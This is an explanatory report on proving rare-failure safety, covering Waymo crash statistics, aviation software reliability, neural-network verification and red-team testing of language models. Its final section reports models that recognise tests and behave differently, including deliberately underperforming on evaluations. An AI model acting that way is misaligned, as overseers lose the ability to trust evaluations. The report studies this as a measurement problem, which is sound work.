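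Of the 159 crashes judged reportable or possibly reportable, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those cars drove 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% fewer crashes per mile. Almost all of the interval's width comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, since the human rate is based on 900,509 crashes.

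The judgements about narratives could move the result far more than sampling error could. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and the ratio depends on how many of them count:

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Ratio to the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 25 | 0.12 |
| Reportable or possibly reportable (published) | 64 | 0.32 |
| All | 372 | 1.84 |

Including all 372 would be unfair, because it would compare even Waymo's most minor crashes with only those human crashes that reached the police. It is more useful to count only the crashes that involved police. Federal records mention police in 68% of the crashes that the researchers called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the others. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes, which would make the ratio about 0.41.

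*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model instead of human readers and reached a similar figure. The model classified 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. Jang also found that narratives often omit important facts. Of 512 crashes for which another part of the form named a police agency, the model classified 237 as unreportable, and their narratives never mentioned the police. A ratio of 0.4 would still mean 60% fewer crashes, so the conclusion holds, but the true uncertainty is wider than 0.25 to 0.40.

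According to the study, front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction because they mostly involve other drivers hitting Waymo's cars from behind. In two-vehicle crashes of this kind, this happened 13 times in 50 million miles. That is 40% less often than human drivers are hit from behind, but the interval for the ratio (0.35 to 1.03) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, 91% less often than human drivers do.

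### Zero deaths and two crashes in Austin

No one died in a crash involving a driverless Waymo car during the IIHS study period. Human drivers on the same kinds of roads were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a 33% chance, e^(−1.1), of having none. Even a fleet with twice that rate would have an 11% chance of having none. The zero-failure bound rules out only a fatal-crash rate more than about 2.7 times the human one.

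Austin was the only city where Waymo appeared to do worse than people, with 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. But its cars had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, when 1.93 would be expected at the human rate. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more, 55% above it. The exact confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the data give almost no evidence about whether Austin was different.

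The apparent excess of crashes in the earlier data was almost certainly noise. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, 38 times as far as in the earlier data. The later figures cover injury crashes rather than all reportable ones, so they don't directly update the earlier rate. Waymo had about 11 injury crashes against 68 expected, or 84% fewer (95% interval 71% to 92%), and 90% fewer airbag crashes.

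Small numbers can also make a company look safer than it is. Waymo's current figures show 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than them would have none 15% of the time. Waymo (2025) had left Atlanta out of its comparisons because the cars had driven too few miles there.

### Deaths since 2024

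At least two people have since died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after a collision with a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries only as a combined total, so there may have been other deaths. It says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

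A rough calculation supports that explanation. At the human rate in the IIHS study, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had two, its rate would be a third of the human rate, but the exact confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.04 to 1.21, so it includes 1, which would mean no improvement. A third fatal crash would raise the estimate to half the human rate and the upper end of the interval to about 1.5.

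RAND's figure of 275 million miles is based on deaths per mile on all American roads, so it doesn't quite fit here. The IIHS rate is higher, counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and covers only city streets. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to support "no worse than people". With two fatal crashes, the requirement rises to about 286 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

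The three serious crashes are indirect evidence about deaths. If Waymo's serious crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers, a 95% reduction in serious crashes implies a similar reduction in deaths. There are too few cases to check that assumption, and two deaths so far, compared with three serious crashes, give no particular reason to trust it.

### New software and new cities

Waymo's total covers years of software and hardware changes, so it doesn't describe any single version. The company replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent driving dominates the total anyway. The second point is true, since 37% of all the miles date from the first half of 2026. Comparing the June total with Waymo's December figures gives about 64 injury crashes in those six months against 361 expected, again 82% fewer. In *Comparison of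 Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 80% fewer over the first 7.1 million miles. The reduction has been steady, so the good average is unlikely to come mainly from older versions.

However, a steady average would not reveal one bad update. A faulty release that drove a million miles at the human crash rate before engineers withdrew it would cause about three extra injury crashes, too few to notice in a total of 183.

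The reduction in injury crashes is 65% in Los Angeles, 71% in Phoenix, 84% in Austin, 87% in Atlanta and 90% in San Francisco. From these figures, the random-effects method used for the sepsis alerts gives a prediction interval of about 20% to about 96% for the reduction in a new city.

Most of that spread comes from the human drivers. Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. A city planning for Waymo's arrival might do better to assume a rate in Waymo's usual range and compare it with the rate for its own drivers. If those drivers have only 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, a Waymo rate of 0.67 would be 55% lower.

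Even that forecast assumes conditions like those the cars already drive in. None of the cities where they now operate gets much snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo says it has driven too little on motorways to compare crash rates there separately. Motorway crashes happen at higher speeds, so results from city streets are a poor basis for claims about motorways.

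### Empty cars

A driverless taxi often travels empty, for example on its way to a charging depot, so it has no occupants to injure if it crashes. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 6 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and the 81% reduction in injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues report would have been about 74%.

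Jang's larger set of severe crashes from several companies shows the same effect. Someone was injured in 66% of the crashes with human drivers and 28% of the driverless ones. The figure rises to 44% for driverless crashes with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Like Waymo, Teoh and colleagues also regard having fewer people at risk as a real benefit, not just a statistical distortion. Extra traffic could cancel that benefit, but on Waymo's figures this would take more than five taxi miles for every human-driven mile replaced.

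### Who supplies the numbers

Waymo reports its own mileage, and no federal rule requires companies to publish it. Only a very large error in the mileage would reverse the result. Waymo's injury-crash rate would match the human rate only if its true mileage were less than a fifth of the published figure.

The crash reports also come from the companies, though the law requires them to file these reports. In 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise, then a rival taxi operator, for failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The wording of a report can also matter. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified it as the striking vehicle from the company's narrative in only seven.

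Insurance claims offer a partial check, because they come from the other people in a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, and the mileage figures again came from Waymo, so the check is not fully independent.

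### Average drivers and better ones

The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than this group does not make a fleet "safe". A passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver may gain less than the headline figure suggests. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes shrinks to 64% when compared with careful drivers.

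In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo said it wanted a benchmark based on a driver who is behaving safely. It now defends comparison with the average driver as the right way to measure how its service changes overall road safety. It also has a practical reason for using the average, since nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, and a crash rate can't be calculated without that figure. The insurance study came closer to a safe-driver benchmark by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent car models, who make fewer claims than average. Waymo's claim rates were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injuries.

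### Companies that publish no mileage

None of these results applies to other driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies had given to Californian regulators and found that, in San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers and Cruise considerably more often. Cruise has since closed its taxi service. Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate current crash rates for its rivals.

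Jang's study tries to avoid this problem by comparing the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But a company's cars could have a favourable mix of crashes and still crash twice as often as human drivers. Waymo also accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, so the results provide little evidence about other companies.

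Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make companies report mileage by month and place, and to record crashes in the same categories the police use. They don't expect reading narratives by hand to remain practical as fleets grow.

### What simulation adds

Crash rates can be measured only after the cars have driven the miles, so developers can't use them to justify the first driverless journey or the release of a new version. Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that test driving alone could not establish safety beforehand, and that developers would need other methods, including simulation.

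Engineers can get more information from supervised driving by simulating what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over, and counting the collisions that would have followed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) combined simulated and actual collisions from 6.1 million miles with trained operators. The car ran into the vehicle ahead in only one of these collisions, which was simulated. The sample was large enough to reveal moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not in the rate of severe ones.

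Waymo has also recreated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Developers can test each new release in the same situations before it reaches the road and compare it with the previous release case by case.

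The 100% result from Chandler is weaker evidence than it seems. In every case in the set, a person made a fatal mistake, such as speeding or running a red light. Software that obeys the rules will avoid many of these mistakes almost by design. The set contains no crashes caused by mistakes that only software makes, such as misreading an unusual object. The result also depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

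Real crashes can test the simulator's assumptions. If it predicts one injury crash per million miles for a new release, there should be about ten in ten million miles on the road, and twenty would be a clear sign that the simulator is too optimistic. The same check for fatal crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles, and Waymo would have replaced the release many times by then. Waymo therefore decides whether to put a release on the road using a safety case that combines simulation with other evidence, and the crash record serves as a later check on that process.

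## Aircraft systems: failure rates too low to test

For airliners, civil aviation regulators usually expect any failure that could cause the loss of the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No fleet could fly enough hours before carrying passengers to test this target. By comparison, Waymo's cars have driven almost far enough to test a claim about deaths.

The figure comes from a rough calculation in guidance on large aeroplanes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures allows each a rate of one per billion flight hours.

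The target is strict but not absurd. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of suffering a given catastrophic failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically.

### Three billion hours

The zero-failure bound requires about 3 billion hours without a failure to support the target with 95% confidence. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years of continuous flight to accumulate them. The 10% figure implies that the fleet of 1,000 flies only about 100 million hours in its lifetime, so even a lifetime without a failure would provide only a thirtieth of the required hours.

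A second 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reaches the same conclusion from a slightly stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that a unit meeting this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

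Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would take at least as long as running it in real time.

### Debugging and redundancy

Engineers who fix each fault as it appears make faster progress, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

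Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six experimental programs to the point where each would be reliable enough. Finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Redundancy looks more promising, since it works well for hardware. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version gives a wrong output once in a million executions, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them are wrong together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, and testing only has to show that each version meets the one-in-a-million rate.

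This result depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that without this assumption, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

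One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Say one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails once in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in 100 million inputs. The pair actually fails together once in 100,000, a thousand times as often, even if the programmers never spoke to each other.

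Testing cannot rule out joint failures at the level required. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and the system hundreds of times more reliable than it is. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* that using separately written versions brings some improvement. But nobody can tell how much without measuring the joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

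### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main statistical response is to use what engineers know before testing starts. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend one in that much detail. Even a prior that looks neutral can be optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many demands (occasions on which a system must act) a system has to handle without failure to support a 99% chance of handling the next 46. The answer is 4,602 if the analyst treats all failure rates as equally likely, but between 39,000 and 47,000 if the analyst keeps only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest.

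Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this second approach. In the version given by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor makes one main statement: "I am θ sure that the failure rate is at most ε." The question is how sure the assessor can be, after n trials without a failure, that the rate is at most some looser limit p. Infinitely many priors fit the statement, and the method takes the one that gives the lowest answer. For a test without failures, it works like this:

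1. The share θ of the belief must lie at or below ε. Put all of it at ε, where a run without failures is least likely, so that the run supports the claim as little as possible.
2. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Put it just above p. Any lower and it would count in favour of the claim; any higher and a run without failures would rule it out more easily.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to these two points.

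The resulting confidence that the failure rate is at most p is:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an emergency system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and they want to claim 1 in 10,000. (Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines of the time let nobody assume better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.) The system then handles 10,000 demands without a failure. A system at the first rate would do so with probability 0.905, and one at the second with probability 0.368, so the confidence is:

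0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957, or about 96%

Testing alone gives 63% confidence, because a system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing the test. Only the 96% is a probability that the claim is true, and the two figures differ in the same way as credible and confidence intervals.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Confidence in 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 trials | After 30,000 trials |
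|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 62% |
| 50% | 71% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.3% |
| No prior (testing alone) | 63% | 95% |

Most of the 96% confidence existed before the test, which only reduced the doubt from 10% to about 4%. With a weak prior, the method requires more testing than the classical calculation does. No amount of testing can support a limit below ε. Being 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 gives no reason to believe it is as low as 1 in a million, and the least favourable prior assigns no probability to rates below ε.

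A single failure greatly reduces confidence. The least favourable prior then moves the 90% from ε down to the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, because a nearly perfect system would hardly ever have failed. If that lowest rate is 1 in 10 million, one failure in the 10,000 trials cuts confidence from 96% to about 2%. If the assessor allows for a perfect system, confidence falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result, though it seems too harsh, accurately reflects how little the assessor has been willing to state. A more detailed prior would make the drop smaller, if the assessor could defend one.

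A prior that is conservative for one question may also not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for judging whether the failure rate is below p can be too optimistic for estimating the expected rate. Coarse records can cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor whose logs record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They find that even attempts to use such logs cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

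The formula also assumes independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about this in the calculation. But small departures from independence can change the answer considerably.

Prior confidence reduces the testing needed for the aviation target, but by far too little to make testing practical. With 90% prior confidence in one failure per 10 billion hours, claiming one per billion at 95% confidence takes about 830 million hours without a failure. That is roughly a quarter of the classical figure, but still about 95,000 years for one aircraft. With 95% prior confidence, no testing is necessary, so the argument at these rates depends almost entirely on the prior.

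### What could justify the 90%

A company's track record is the obvious source of confidence that its next system will meet the requirement. If the company has developed n similar systems that all met the requirement, and nobody had a prior opinion about its chance of success, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give a probability of 90%.

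But someone has to establish that those eight systems were successes. Showing that one system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 demands without a failure, so showing it for all eight takes about 2.4 million. That is feasible for a product with many copies in service, but not when the target is one failure per 10 billion hours. The new system must also resemble the old ones, and a company's first neural network has little in common with its last eight conventional programs. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

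Simplicity is another possible source of confidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, study programs simple enough that they might never fail in a particular environment. An assessor could state a probability that such a program is perfect and raise it as the program runs without failing. A short program that compares two altitudes might qualify, but a network that recognises runways almost certainly would not, because there will always be some image it gets wrong.

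Zhao, Salako and colleagues therefore suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem that can override the learned part, such as one that stops a car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. This makes the fallback more complex and the 90% harder to defend.

I would not accept 90% on the strength of a good development process alone.

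A sceptical assessor could reasonably say this because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, software engineers have made many strong claims for particular methods with little evidence of how often those methods succeed.

### Drawing tests from real operation

All of these formulas assume that testers draw their trials at random from the operational distribution. Otherwise, the measured accuracy can differ from the accuracy in operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%.

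Weighting two animals is easy, but weather, terrain, traffic and equipment combine in far too many ways for anyone to list a probability for each combination. Wiesbrock's proposal, with train operation as its example, breaks the work into steps:

1. List everything the system may meet, with its properties, and divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.
2. Estimate how common each class is on its own.
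3. Describe how the properties depend on each other with simple functions, for example that summer days tend to be warmer. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.
4. Draw test cases at random from the result, and turn each one into a concrete test, usually in simulation.
5. Stop after a number of cases fixed by the required failure rate and the acceptable risks of a wrong verdict.

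Wiesbrock's formula gives about 315,000 test cases for a limit of 1 failure in 10,000, assuming the system's true failure rate is half that limit and allowing a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a system and a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting one. The number of cases is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of one in a billion would require more than 30 billion.

Simulated tests on that scale are now conceivable. Ten thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would simulate 3 billion flight hours in 300 hours. It is harder to know whether the simulation matches reality. If a system fails in 1% of encounters with a rare kind of icing, and the simulation produces that icing a tenth as often as it really occurs, the estimated failure rate from that icing will be ten times too low, however many cases the computers run. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, the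 conditions that cause failures may be so rare that nobody has measured how often they occur.

As with Waymo's simulator, real-world results can expose errors in the model only when failures are fairly common. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example of 17 near-misses in 500 road tests and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a large enough difference to suggest that the simulator underestimates the near-miss rate. They also point out that testers who pick hard scenarios can still estimate an overall failure rate if they weight each type of scenario by how often it occurs in operation.

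### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those no tester would think to try. The best-known example for neural networks in aviation involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system looks up its advice in large tables, and researchers trained 45 small networks to give the same advice, which cut the memory needed from about 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes.

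Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each has 300 internal units that pass on a positive value unchanged and otherwise output zero. Once every unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check exactly. There are 2^300 possible combinations, far too many to try, so Reluplex considers a unit's two cases separately only when necessary.

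One property is that the network will not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for 42 of the networks. It also found an input that violates another property, which is useful because engineers can then retrain the network or restrict its use.

Such a proof does not cover errors in the five numbers, for example when the radar reports the wrong distance. It covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, and a network can satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in other situations. Whether good advice prevents a collision depends on how both aircraft then move. The proof's arithmetic can also differ from the network's. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can make an image-recognition network violate a property that a verifier had "proved" for it.

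The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 show how much the sensors and the specification matter. The flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because faulty sensor readings indicated that it was too high. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code matched the specification would have succeeded.

ACAS Xu is also unusually well suited to proof, because engineers can define "straight ahead and approaching" numerically. Nobody has a comparable definition of "a picture containing a runway", so proofs about vision systems can usually establish only narrower properties, such as that small changes in brightness will not alter the answer.

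A proof can justify a stronger prior in the Bayesian calculation for the part of the system it covers, but it cannot supply a failure rate for the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even an assessor who found out a proof was wrong would learn nothing from that about whether the true failure rate was high or low.

### What regulators accept instead

Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem by not requiring a failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote DO-178A, the industry standard at the time, which concluded that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". A later version, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers must, for example, trace code to requirements and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome.

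This evidence describes how carefully people built the software, and it is poorly suited to neural networks. Engineers cannot trace a network's individual weights to requirements, and a few tests can run every line of its code while checking very little of what it has learned.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which it set out in a 2024 concept paper on systems that assist people or team up with them. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions, keep the test data separate, and provide evidence that performance will carry over to new inputs. They must also monitor the system in service. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn this approach into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

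The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use, and proposes to start with low-risk applications and build on experience. It is a plan and does not set requirements that an applicant can meet.

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write many of the technical standards that regulators recognise, began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Its drafts cover models that stop learning before they enter service. Like DO-178C, it focuses on the development process, but it adds requirements for data and training.

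None of this evidence measures a rate of one in a billion, so the aircraft's design has to provide the remaining assurance. If a network gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses one in 100,000 of those outputs, the combination would meet the target of one in a billion if the two rates can be multiplied. Both rates are high enough to test. But multiplying them brings back the independence problem of 1993, because fog could easily cause the network and the monitor to fail together. The safest ways to address this are to use a different kind of sensor for the monitor, or to give the network a role in which its failure would not be catastrophic.

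## Dangerous assistance from language models: safety tests, user trials and safety cases

Before releasing a powerful language model, a developer usually wants to claim that the model gives no meaningful help towards mass harm, such as a biological attack or a very destructive cyberattack. Aircraft makers have a target of about one failure in a billion flight hours, but no regulator has set a comparable figure for this claim, and nobody could wait for enough disasters to measure the actual rate.

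A claim that a language model doesn't give dangerous assistance can mean that the model refuses dangerous requests, or that its answers would be of little use to an attacker even if it never refused. Developers test refusals by sending the model harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. Usefulness is harder to test because it requires trials in which people attempt a difficult task with and without a model. A safety case then combines all this evidence into an argument about whether to release the model.

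### What 520 clean answers are worth

AdvBench, a widely used public test, consists of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers, we can conclude from the zero-failure bound, with 95% confidence, that its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

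Suppose the model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% of such requests or 0.05%. A clean result has a 59% chance at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower one. Dividing 59% by 77% gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one rate over the other:

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

A ratio of 1 would favour neither. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so someone who began with even odds on the higher rate ends with odds of 0.77 to 1. The test has lowered their probability for the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to 43.5%.

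The same test is strong evidence about more common harms. Each row of the table compares a rate with half that rate, starting from even odds. The percentages follow from Kaur's formulas.

| Higher rate | Chance of the higher rate after a clean result | After one harmful answer in 520 | Clean answers needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 43.5% | 61% | 4,602 |
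| 0.01% | 49.3% | 66% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 49.9% | 67% | 460,514 |

At a rate of 1%, a tester would expect about five harmful answers, so seeing one or none is evidence for the lower rate. At 0.01%, the tester would expect to see none under either hypothesis. In that case, a single harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence as none, on the logarithmic scale that Kaur uses.

These results depend partly on the choice of rival hypothesis. Kaur halves the rate because developers most often report improvements of that size. If the alternative to 0.1% is instead a model that never gives a harmful answer, a clean result lowers the probability that the rate is 0.1% from 50% to 37%, rather than to 43.5%, but this is still weak evidence.

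How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O, the developer should release it only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O). With L at 100 and even odds, the developer needs 915 clean answers for a harmful-answer rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. Raising L from 100 to a million only triples both numbers, because the required number grows with the logarithm of L. The size of the test therefore depends far more on how rare harmful answers are than on how serious the harm is.

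The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Even 100,000 independent requests with no dangerous answers could not halve the odds of any particular rate below about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of dangerous answer is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. The rate also depends on the grading. A grader who counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate, which is easier to test, but those answers may be no use to an attacker.

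### Similar requests and unlike users

All these numbers depend on the requests being independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If the 520 requests came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Published results often omit the information readers need to correct for this. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2% (exact interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would encounter.

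A test set can also differ from what people really type. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test requests resembled each other much more than they resembled ordinary use. This is a minor flaw in a test meant to imitate attackers. A more serious problem is that nobody can check whether the tests resemble real attackers' requests, because no large public collection of those seems to exist.

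### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Skilled testers who adapt to a model's answers can learn more from one attempt than from thousands of fixed requests if their attempts succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones.

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a team can get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to get one from a new model, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11, which lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to 10%. With a fixed list of prompts, if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe models 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the probability as much.

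Now suppose another team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, perhaps because it counts nearly harmless answers as successes. When this team fails, a 50% probability that the model is unsafe falls only to 40%. If the team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would be no evidence of safety. The two teams have the same success rate against unsafe models, so a company that publishes only that rate hasn't shown how strongly a failure suggests that a model is safe.

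To measure the 90%, testers need a model they know is dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. Measuring the 10% or 85% is harder because it requires models known to be safe. Testers must also count an expert's messages as a single attempt when each is based on the last reply, even if there are a hundred of them.

### When the model recognises the test

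Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Every calculation above assumes that tests sample the behaviour users will meet. That assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, though recognising a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

Suppose a model would give harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests in real use, but recognises 80% of test requests as tests and always refuses those. Its rate in the test is then 0.2%, so it has a 35% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 requests, compared with 0.5% if it couldn't recognise tests. After a clean result, the tester would wrongly report that the rate in real use is below 0.57%. If the alternative is a model with half the rate and the same ability to recognise tests, and the two are equally likely before the test, a clean result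 lowers the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to 37%. It would fall to 7% if neither model could recognise tests.

If the model recognises every request, a test in which it refuses them all provides no evidence. The refusals then all follow from a single fact about the model, so 520 of them are no more informative than one.

The same problem affects tests of ability. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately do badly on evaluations they detect, which would make them look less capable than they are. Checking the test on a known dangerous model doesn't solve this if that model is worse at detecting tests than the new one. Developers can make their tests look more like ordinary use. They can also compare test results with samples of real conversations, but only after release, when people are already using the model.

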